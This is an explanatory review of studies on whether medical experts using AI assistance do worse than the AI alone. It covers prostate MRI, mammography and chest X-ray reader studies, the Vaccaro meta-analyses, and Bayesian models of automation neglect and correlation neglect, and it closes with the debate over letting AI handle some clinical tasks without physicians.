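# When AI alone beats experts using AI: remove the human, or redesign the assistance?

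## What it means for assisted readers to fall short of the AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can interpret many kinds of case that once went only to trained specialists, including mammograms, prostate scans and X-rays of children. In most experiments, an expert examines the case, sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. A common result is that experts do better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

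Researchers disagree about what to do when AI alone outperforms experts using it. Some conclude that humans should leave certain tasks entirely to the AI. Others blame the way the AI's output is presented to experts and want to change it. A third group proposes a compromise in which the AI handles some cases and people handle the rest. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where an error can mean a missed cancer or a needless biopsy.

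In radiology, a reader is the person who interprets a scan. Here the word means any expert who interprets a case. An assisted reader sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. "AI alone" means the AI's output is the final decision, with no human review.

### Three quantities and two comparisons

The dispute depends on three measurements: how well the human does alone (H), how well the AI does alone (AI), and how well the human does with the AI (HAI). *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two ways the combination can succeed. Augmentation means that the human does better with the AI than without it (HAI > H). Synergy, which other authors call complementarity, means that the human with the AI does better than both the human alone and the AI alone (HAI > max(H, AI)).

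Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, define synergy as the combination beating both the human and the AI. Augmentation requires only that it beat the human. Assisted readers who fall short of the AI have achieved only augmentation, with accuracy between that of the unaided human and that of the AI alone.

Which comparison matters depends on the alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible yardstick where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where full automation is allowed, an organisation that cares only about accuracy would do best to use either the human or the AI alone, whichever is more accurate, unless the combination beats both.

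Some simple bookkeeping shows how a helpful AI system and a competent expert can together do worse than the AI system. Campagner and colleagues sort each decision by whether the human's own judgement was right, whether the AI's output was right, and whether the final decision was right, which gives eight possible patterns. For the comparison with the AI alone, only the cases where the final decision departs from the AI's output make a difference:

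accuracy of the assisted reader − accuracy of the AI = share of cases where the reader corrects a wrong output − share of cases where the reader overturns a correct one.

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a reader working alone would be right in 80. With the AI's output, the reader corrects 5 of its 10 errors but overturns 8 of its 90 correct answers, so the final decisions are right in 87 cases. That is 7 more than the reader would get right alone, but 3 fewer than the AI would. A more accurate AI system leaves the reader fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overturn.

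### How reader studies measure accuracy

The percentage of correct answers is often too crude a measure for medicine, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm have different consequences. Radiologists therefore report both sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the reader flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the reader clears. Each is easy to raise at the expense of the other. For example, a reader who flagged every patient would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

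The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, avoids this trade-off because it is calculated from scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. The reader or AI system scores each case for suspicion, say from 0 to 100. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a clinic cannot act on a ranking alone. Someone still has to choose the score above which patients go for a biopsy, and two systems with the same AUROC can perform differently at that cutoff.

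Differences in reader skill and case difficulty also complicate the comparison between assisted and unassisted reading. Researchers often address this with a crossover reader study, in which every reader interprets the same cases twice, once with the AI's output and once without, so that readers are compared with themselves. The two sessions are some weeks apart to let memories of the cases fade. Half of the cases come with AI assistance in the first session and the other half in the second, so that practice does not favour either condition. The AI's own scores on the same cases provide the third quantity, its performance alone.

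### The prostate MRI study

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually large study of this kind. It included 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries. Of these, 34 counted as experts because they had read more than 1,000 prostate scans in total and more than 200 a year. The 360 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) examinations came from four European centres, and 122 of the men had clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer above the lowest grade. Biopsies or surgical specimens confirmed the presence of cancer, and at least three years of follow-up confirmed its absence. The researchers split readers and examinations into six groups, so that each reader interpreted 60 examinations twice, four weeks apart.

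The AI system combined the five best algorithms from an international competition that had used more than 10,000 examinations. When assisted, readers saw a map of suspicious areas laid over the scan and a score from 1 to 10 for the patient as a whole. With or without the AI, they had the patient's age, prostate volume and blood-test results. For every examination they gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and graded any lesions on PI-RADS, the standard five-point scale for prostate MRI.

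Unassisted readers reached an AUROC of 0.882, readers with AI assistance reached 0.916, and the AI alone reached 0.947. The improvement from assistance was well beyond what chance would explain, and it closed about half of the gap between the unassisted readers and the AI.

Assistance also improved decisions that would affect patients. When a PI-RADS grade of 3 or more counted as positive, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, which Twilt and colleagues equate to three more cancers found and ten fewer false alarms in the test set. The readers did take the AI's output into account. They gave a different PI-RADS grade with assistance in a third of the 3,660 paired readings, and in 17% the scan changed from negative to positive or the reverse. Less experienced readers gained more, with a rise of 0.053 in AUROC against 0.018 for the experts, and with assistance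 they outscored unassisted experts.

The gap between the assisted readers and the AI should be interpreted with some caution. Twilt and colleagues planned significance tests only for assisted against unassisted reading, and they report none for this gap. The two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.893 to 0.938 for assisted readers, 0.927 to 0.968 for the AI). The examinations also came from the same consortium's collection in which the AI had already performed well, while the readers worked at an unfamiliar online workstation and saw a reduced set of images. These conditions may have widened the gap, though it is hard to say by how much.

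Twilt and colleagues suggest two responses to this result. Readers might get more out of the AI with longer training in what its scores mean. Alternatively, the AI could diagnose patients on its own when its confidence is high, and human readers could diagnose the rest.

### When the answer depends on the measure

Mammography studies show a similar ordering. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, summarises a Korean study by Lee and colleagues on 200 mammograms. With assistance, specialist breast radiologists improved from an AUROC of 0.813 to 0.884, and general radiologists from 0.684 to 0.833. The generalists gained more than twice as much as the specialists but still scored below them, and the AI alone scored higher than both groups, at 0.915. In a 2025 Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in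 Mammography by Radiologists*, assistance brought junior residents to 0.86 and senior residents to 0.89, but neither gain was statistically significant, and the AI alone scored 0.93.

Two other studies report sensitivity and specificity separately, and in them the ranking differs between the two measures. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026), five readers looked for strokes that are hard to see on MRI. The AI alone caught 94.1% of the strokes (sensitivity) but correctly cleared only half of the patients without one (specificity). Assisted readers caught 90.6% and cleared 84.0%, while unassisted readers caught 74.6% and cleared 88.8%. If a hospital gives the two measures equal weight, the averages are 81.7% for unassisted readers, 72.1% for the AI and 87.3% for assisted readers, so the combination outperforms both,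 which is synergy. A hospital that cared only about missed strokes would still rank the AI alone first.

The opposite happened in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025), where three radiologists read abdominal X-rays for a condition in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. The AI's sensitivity and specificity were both 81.7%. With its help, the radiologists' specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, above the AI's, but their sensitivity fell slightly and stayed below 50%. The average of their sensitivity and specificity rose from 63.4% to 70.3%, still well below the AI's 81.7%. That average probably overstates their performance, because missed cases matter more than false alarms when screening for a dangerous condition.

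A claim that the AI beats the assisted reader always refers to a particular measure at a particular cutoff, and a reader who looks worse on one measure may still contribute something on another. Differences in measures and cutoffs also make radiology studies hard to combine. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 systematic review, rates the evidence that assistance helps X-ray readers as moderate and the evidence on stand-alone AI for X-rays as low. It judges the studies too different to pool their results.

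### The pooled evidence

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled results across fields by converting them to a common scale, Hedges' g. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, with tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Here, a positive value means the human with AI did better than the comparison.

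In October 2026 the same researchers published a self-updating successor in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and few of its studies were in the 2024 paper. The table compares the two, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative |
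| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Human with AI against human alone | g = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), from 370 effect sizes | g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), from 1,955 effect sizes |
| Human with AI against the better of the two | g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), from 370 effect sizes | g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |

In both periods, AI assistance helped people on average, but people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. This shortfall does not seem to be specific to older AI systems.

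The overall average is less informative than the two groups of results behind it. Where the AI alone was better than the human alone, the 2024 meta-analysis found that the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Where the human was better, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). The overall average is negative because the AI was better than the human in 249 of the 370 comparisons, about two thirds. Experiments with weaker AI systems would have produced a higher average.

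Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with three tasks from one research group, which kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same throughout. The AI was right 73% of the time both on fake hotel reviews and on pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, participants were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. By the count above, participants overturned more correct outputs than they corrected wrong ones on the hotel reviews, a net loss of 4 cases in 100 compared with the AI alone, while on the birds they had a net gain of 17 in 100. This comparison doesn't explain why people who are weaker at a task would also be worse at deciding when to overrule the AI, but the pattern fits the prostate study, where the AI was also better at the task than the readers.

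Results also varied by task. There were losses in tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, such as diagnosis (g = −0.27), and gains in tasks that involved creating content, such as text or images (g = 0.19). The estimated gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. Expertise made no visible difference, as the pooled effect was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

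### How far to trust the averages

The 2026 update included only studies that reported results for humans with and without AI, but it did not require results for the AI alone. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments with an AI-alone arm, and those experiments may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 outliers from the 54 experiments that measured the AI alone, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

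Both meta-analyses also combine very dissimilar results. I², the percentage of variation between effect sizes that chance in sampling participants cannot explain, exceeds 90% in both meta-analyses and for both comparisons. The supplement to the 2024 preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gives the variance of the true effects on synergy as 1.19, which means a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between −2.4 and +1.9. Among decision tasks that scored accuracy, 44% of the effects were positive. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular clinic, and it is more useful to know whether the human or the AI is stronger there.

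AI agents carried out nearly every step of the update, from searching for papers to extracting numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and describe this as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. A second AI agent, from a different developer's model family, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes from the 30 papers whose data it checked. This is some reassurance, but models from different families can share mistakes. The close match with the 2024 result, which human researchers compiled, is a better reason for confidence.

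Luck in the test scores can also make the combination look worse than it is, because synergy requires it to beat the better of two scores, the human's and the AI's. Suppose that a human and an AI system are each truly right 80% of the time, and that a short test independently gives each of them either 75% or 85%, with equal probability. Both score 75% in one test out of four, and at least one scores 85% in the other three, so the better score averages 82.5%. If the human with AI is also truly right 80% of the time, the combination averages 80% on the same test and appears 2.5 points worse, although all three are equally accurate.

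Short tests make this distortion worse. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some experiments estimate accuracy from 500 images and others from as few as 15. If two independent scorers each had a true accuracy of 80%, the better measured score would average about 86% on 15 images but only 81% on 500. The distortion is smaller when everyone answers the same cases, because an easy batch then raises all the scores together. It is almost absent when one partner is much more accurate, because luck then seldom changes which score is higher. It may therefore explain part of the pooled shortfall where the human and the AI are similarly accurate, but hardly any of the prostate result, where the AI led the unaided readers by 0.065 over 360 examinations.

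Averaging over many people before choosing the better score also helps. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) does this for a task in which participants manage inventory with advice from a conventional algorithm and, in one condition, from a language model as well. The combination scored 0.5338 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.4842 for the better of human and AI. So synergy is possible under a demanding comparison, at least in that task.

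The experiments may also give people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had a single session, no practice and a median of 30 trials, and participants never found out whether their answers were right. The effect on synergy was g = 0.12 in experiments that gave this feedback and −0.17 in those that did not. Neither figure is credibly different from zero, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. But they concede that feedback teaches little when it is noisy or late, and in medicine it is often both.

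### Division of labour

In nearly all of these experiments, the human and the AI both attempt the whole decision, and the human then makes the final choice. A few divide the work in advance. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three such experiments, with four effect sizes. Their average was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The 2026 update had more data and found that some division of labour was associated with greater augmentation (p = 0.005) and greater synergy (p = 0.031).

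The preprint's supplement describes the three early experiments. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on the features that an AI system used to assess a patient, and the system then produced the assessment. It reached 93% accuracy, compared with 87% without the therapists' input and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, an AI system assigned each image to itself or a human, depending on which it estimated to be more reliable for that image. The pair reached 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for the human alone. In the third, an AI system drafted summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's own summaries and 5.8 for those people wrote unaided.

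These results justify running experiments, but they don't yet justify reorganising a clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the studies one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the differences as descriptive. Experiments that divide the labour may differ from the others in their tasks, participants or the strength of their AI systems. Dividing the labour can also go wrong, as it did in the summary-writing experiment, where the weaker writer produced the first draft.

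## Why experts with AI help do worse than the AI alone

In principle, AI assistance should never make an expert less accurate. An expert who sees the AI's output can ignore it and do as well as she would alone, or copy it and do as well as the AI. If she gave each piece of information the right weight, she would do at least as well as either. Experts who use the AI but do worse than it does alone must therefore be weighing some information wrongly, unless they are pursuing a goal that the accuracy measure leaves out.

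Weighing evidence correctly means following Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a disease by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The odds are the number of patients who have the disease for every patient who does not. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the evidence turns up in patients with the disease as in patients without it.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects 1 patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the diseased patients and 1% of the healthy ones. A flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70, which raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on different evidence, the second flag multiplies the odds by 70 again, and the probability reaches 83.1%.

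The second multiplication is only valid if the two flags are independent. If the doctor and the AI both flagged the X-ray because of the same shadow, the AI's flag adds little information. In the extreme case it adds none, and the probability is still 6.5% when the doctor believes it is 83%. Treating related flags as independent is called correlation neglect, one of the errors researchers have looked for in experts who use AI.

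### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how professional radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own judgement in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023 and revised in August 2026. The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. For each possible finding, they gave the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

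In the experiment's four conditions, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray, so the history was contextual information, meaning facts the human has and the AI lacks.

One group of 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each condition and never saw the same patient twice. A second group of 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. Memory of earlier readings may affect later ones, but repeated readings show how a radiologist's judgement of the same patient changes when the AI's prediction is added.

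Most X-ray findings have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues built a reference standard from expert opinion. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, read all 324 cases with the clinical history. A finding counted as present if their probability estimates for it averaged above 50%, so accuracy in this experiment means agreement with these specialists. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air appears to fill part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

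The participants also learned how the AI's developers had trained it and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research, studied 50 example cases with its predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate.

### Where the predictions helped and where they hurt

The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Most radiologists would have agreed more closely with the specialists if they had copied the AI's predictions. Yet seeing those predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

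Agarwal and colleagues measured each reader's error as the distance between the reader's probability and the standard, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. The clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%, which is more than chance would easily explain. The AI's predictions raised it by 0.003, which is well within chance. The predictions still influenced the radiologists, since the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when they saw them.

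The radiologists moved their assessments towards those of an AI that was more accurate than most of them, but their average accuracy did not improve because gains in some cases were offset by similar losses in others. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, its predictions brought the radiologists' assessments closer to the specialists'. When it gave a probability in the middle of the range, the radiologists did worse than without it. High probabilities were too rare to show whether the AI helped, so the benefit is clear only where the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

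The AI's predictions helped radiologists when they were unsure about a case and hurt their performance when they were already confident, and usually right, that the finding was absent. Across all their cases, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, examined who benefits from AI help, using the same 227 radiologists but 15 findings instead of two. After turning each probability into a yes or no at 50%, he found that the radiologists agreed with the specialists in 90.1% of assessments without the AI and 90.6% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more, as expected, because they had more errors to correct. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched how often they were right also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in this match. These are only associations,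 but they fit the idea that using advice well depends partly on knowing how far to trust oneself.

### Three errors in weighing the AI's output

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula that economists have long applied to errors in judgement. It works with the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without the AI

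The AI's evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A reader who follows Bayes' rule gives full weight to both this evidence (b = 1) and her own view (d = 1), and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. Automation neglect means giving the AI too little weight relative to one's own view (b < d), and automation bias means giving it too much (b > d).

The two errors have different consequences. Suppose a radiologist gives a finding odds of 1 to 4, a 20% probability, and would recommend treatment if the odds were better than even. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 8, so the correct odds are 2 to 1 and she should recommend treatment. If she has b = 0.5 and d = 1, she multiplies her odds by only 2.8 (the square root of 8), reaches a probability of 41% and doesn't recommend treatment. She misses a chance to improve her decision, but it is the same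 one she would have made without the AI.

Now suppose the likelihood ratio is only 2. The correct odds are 1 to 2, a probability of 33%, so she should not recommend treatment. If b = 3, she multiplies her odds by 2 three times, reaches 67% and recommends treatment that she would have rightly withheld without the AI. Automation bias can therefore make a reader do worse than she would alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect can't do this as long as the reader gives her own view its proper weight (d = 1). Her estimate then moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes her decision, the new decision is better.

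Correlation neglect can make a reader overconfident, and it can also move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients and the AI gives it a probability of 30%. Someone who knows nothing else should become more suspicious. But suppose the radiologist has noticed a shadow, and that among patients with such a shadow the AI usually gives about 60% when the finding is present and about 30% when it is not. The AI's 30% should then make her less suspicious. If she treats it as a separate opinion, she raises her estimate instead. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, a broader term that covers any failure to allow for what the reader's own judgment and the AI's prediction share.

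### What the radiologists got wrong

Agarwal and colleagues could estimate these errors from the repeated readings because, for each case, they had the AI's predictions and the same radiologist's probabilities with and without them. They used machine learning to estimate how likely a finding was, by the specialists' standard, given both the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's predictions. From this they calculated how much evidence the AI added to what the radiologist already knew. They also calculated how much evidence the AI's prediction would give someone with no other information, and checked which of the two quantities better explained the radiologists' revised probabilities.

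A radiologist can read the same X-ray differently from one session to the next, and this noise could distort the estimates. Agarwal and colleagues corrected for it using other radiologists' readings of the same case.

The radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading, an error called correlation neglect. The version of the model with this error fit their behavior better than two versions without it, with a misfit statistic of 3.3 against 32.2 and 29.3. In the best-fitting version, the weight on the AI's prediction (b) was 0.26, which is strong automation neglect, and the weight on the radiologists' own reading (d) was 0.88. A prediction that would multiply the odds by 10 for someone with no other information multiplied the radiologists' odds by only about 1.8.

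People can both underweight the AI and double-count the evidence they have in common with it, because automation neglect affects how far a reader moves her assessment and correlation neglect affects which evidence she responds to. Both errors are needed to explain the results. Automation neglect alone would have left the radiologists better off across the whole range of AI predictions, but they did worse when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

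Agarwal and colleagues checked this explanation by sorting the assessments according to the effect that correlation neglect should have.

| Expected effect of correlation neglect | Share of assessments | Observed change in error with the AI | Change predicted by the best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader moves the right way, but no further than she should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.018 |
| Reader moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | +0.001 |
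| Reader moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | +0.023 |

Weighted by their shares, the observed changes add up to about +0.002, so the gains and losses almost cancel. The model correctly predicts the direction of each change, while a model without correlation neglect wrongly predicts an improvement in the bottom row. But the best-fitting model predicts only about a fifth of the improvement in the top row, so the radiologists were probably doing something the formula doesn't capture.

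Other reasons for caution are that Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance but not this part of the analysis, and that they compared only a few models. The method also assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything her reading has in common with the AI's. They did rule out one simple alternative, that radiologists fear liability and so only revise their estimates upwards. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, the radiologists lowered their estimates.

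The analysis also does not show why the radiologists made these errors. They may have been poor at combining probabilities, or they may have reasoned sensibly but misunderstood how the AI works. A misunderstanding may be easier to correct than a habit of reasoning, so the cause matters for any attempt to help them.

### How much depends on the standard and the AI

The AI's lead over the radiologists depends heavily on who sets the standard. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists when five specialists set it, but only 43% when Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other participants who had seen the clinical history. A standard built from the participants' own opinions may favour the participants, but the specialists can also be wrong. Under the specialists' standard, the AI outperformed 61% of the radiologists on the cases where the specialists' average was clearly above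 or below 50%.

The benefit of clinical history is also less certain than the headline result suggests. In those clearer cases it is small enough that it could be due to chance, and it disappears when the standard comes from participants who saw only the X-ray. The second result is unsurprising, because a standard set without the history doesn't reflect what the history adds. The measured value of contextual information therefore depends on giving the same information to the people who set the standard.

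Agarwal and colleagues found broadly the same pattern of help and harm under each alternative standard, and also after correcting for radiologists who habitually report probabilities that are too high or too low. The average effect of the AI was less consistent, ranging from a slight improvement under one standard to a slight worsening under another.

The AI is an older image classifier called CheXpert, which its developers described in 2019 and trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding without an explanation. A newer system might be more accurate, and one that also read the clinical history would reduce the radiologists' advantage. The 78% figure is therefore weak evidence about such a system. The errors in weighing may carry over, since they come from how people use a prediction, but radiologists might also trust a different system more or less than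 this one.

### Sensitivity left behind

In the study of intussusception in children described earlier, the three radiologists used AI more unevenly. With the AI's help, their specificity rose above the AI's, but their sensitivity fell from 49.7% to 47.6%, far below the AI's 81.7%.

The test set had 49 children with the condition. The AI caught about 40 of them, and with its help no radiologist caught more than about 25. Each radiologist must therefore have dismissed at least 15 children whom the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologists saw the AI's score for every X-ray and a heat map of the areas that had influenced the score, so they had the information they needed to do better.

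Most of the rise in specificity came from a first-year resident, who cleared 55% of the healthy children without the AI and 92.7% with it. The same resident's sensitivity fell from 59.2% to 51%. The AI seems to have helped this resident dismiss false alarms but not accept real ones. One possible reason is that the AI counted any score above about 0.30 as positive, so a reader might well have taken a positive score of 0.35 as reassurance. In that case, the fault would lie partly in how the score was presented.

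*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* can illustrate automation neglect but cannot show how common it is, because it had only three readers, two of them trainees. All three read the X-rays first without the AI and then with it six months later, so the changes may partly reflect experience gained in between. The gap in sensitivity between the assisted readers and the AI was far larger than chance would explain, but the gap in AUROC (0.792 against 0.862) was not statistically significant.

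### What changes as the AI improves

Amin and colleagues offer a mathematical model of when assistance helps, when it hurts and when the AI should work alone. Their starting point is a simple equation, which holds for squared error and several similar measures of loss:

benefit of AI assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it

The marginal value of the AI's output is how much a perfect user would improve by adding it to what she already knows. The loss from misuse is how far the real user falls short of the perfect one. If the loss is greater than the value, the real user does worse with the AI than she would alone. A more accurate AI is therefore not necessarily a better assistant, because it may have improved only at things the user already knew.

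To make this precise, Amin and colleagues consider a reader who estimates an unknown quantity and wants her average squared error, or loss, to be as small as possible. The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a higher precision means smaller errors. The model has three precisions:

- τ_0 is the precision of what anyone would know before examining the case.
- τ_H is the precision of the human's own information.
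- τ_A is the precision of the AI's information.

The human and the AI each draw on small cues, such as features of a scan or facts from a patient's records. Having more cues makes their judgments more precise. The overlap coefficient, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. At λ = 0, all of the AI's cues are new to the human, and at λ = 1, none are.

A reader with correlation neglect knows how precise each source is but treats the sources as independent. She takes a weighted average of the three, with each weight equal to the source's precision divided by the total, T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A. If the sources really were independent, her loss would be 1/T. But her own errors and the AI's tend to go in the same direction, because they share cues, and so they don't cancel as she expects. This adds a second term:

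loss of the assisted reader = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The human alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), and the AI alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). The table gives rounded values for an example with τ_0 = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.45, where the human alone has a loss of 0.5.

| Precision of the AI (τ_A) | Marginal value of the AI's information | Cost of misuse | Loss of the assisted reader | Loss of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
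| 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.472 | 0.667 |
| 1.2 | 0.097 | 0.015 | 0.418 | 0.455 |
| 1.55 | 0.127 | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| 2 | 0.169 | 0.031 | 0.363 | 0.333 |

When the AI's precision is 1.2, only slightly above the human's, the assisted reader does better than either the human or the AI alone. At about 1.55 she and the AI do equally well, and at 2 the AI alone does better. Assistance helps her throughout this range, and helps her more as the AI improves, but she still falls behind because the AI's own loss falls faster than hers.

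The reader with correlation neglect gives her own estimate too much weight. At a precision of 2, the AI has twice as many cues as she does, and 45% of them are also hers, so it already has 90% of her cues. A perfect user would therefore give her own estimate only about 6% of the weight, but this reader gives it 25% because she thinks of it as a separate opinion. Automation neglect would make matters worse here by shifting still more weight from the AI to her own estimate.

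This is one possible explanation for the pattern in the pooled experiments, where the combination tended to beat both partners when the human was stronger and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A stronger AI leaves the human with less to add, so even a modest error in weighing the two judgments can reduce accuracy more than her contribution improves it. In the model's example, though, the AI does better alone only once it is about 55% more precise than the human, not as soon as it takes the lead.

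Assistance is less likely to help when the overlap is greater. When the human already knows more than half of the AI's cues, a weak AI system makes her less accurate than she is alone, because double-counting the shared cues hurts her accuracy more than the new cues improve it. With the same human and λ = 0.67, assistance does harm until the AI's precision reaches 0.68, and the AI alone does better than the assisted human from about 1.10, so assistance is the best choice only between those two values. Above λ = 0.75, assistance is never the best choice. The human alone does best while she is more precise than the AI, and the AI alone does best once it is more precise than she is.

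The model is simplified, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring λ in real settings to future work. Nobody yet knows whether reading mammograms, for example, falls on the favourable or the unfavourable side of these thresholds. The reader in the model also differs from the radiologists in the experiment, who neglected the overlap and also gave the AI too little weight.

### Whether automation is inevitable

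Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually does better if AI keeps improving and people go on using it in the same way, which they call "stagnant human use of AI". The second condition matters because, in the model, a perfect user always does at least as well as the AI alone, however precise the AI becomes. The case for automation therefore comes entirely from misuse. Reducing correlation neglect would raise the precision at which the AI does better alone. To reduce it, Amin and colleagues suggest training, better interfaces, and AI systems trained to predict what people miss.

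The condition matters less than it may seem when the AI knows nearly everything the human knows. In the example with a precision of 2, a perfect user would have a loss of 0.331, against 0.333 for the AI alone. That improvement would hardly justify paying for her time, a cost the model leaves out.

Automation also requires an AI that can reach the threshold. In the model, the AI's precision cannot exceed the information in its sources. If the human has much contextual information that the AI cannot get, the AI may run out of new cues before it overtakes the assisted reader. New sensors or access to more records would raise this limit. They would also change λ, which Amin and colleagues expect to stay roughly constant only while the AI's sources stay the same.

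Some evidence suggests that people's use of AI changes with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that was introducing AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year.

That is a large change, but not necessarily an improvement. The radiologists may have learned when the AI is right, which would reduce automation neglect, or they may have begun checking its flags less carefully, which would be a step towards automation bias. Either would lower the rejection rate, so finding out which happened requires a separate check of how many flags were correct.

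## The case for taking the human out of some tasks

If experts keep misusing an AI system that is more accurate than they are, a hospital could let the system decide without them. The most prominent recent argument for doing so is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla, who runs an online clinic.

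American medical organisations generally want AI to stay in a supporting role. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from physicians who use AI, while care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues expect the reverse in five tasks:

- eliciting medically relevant information
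- establishing a differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms
- specifying diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows clinical guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

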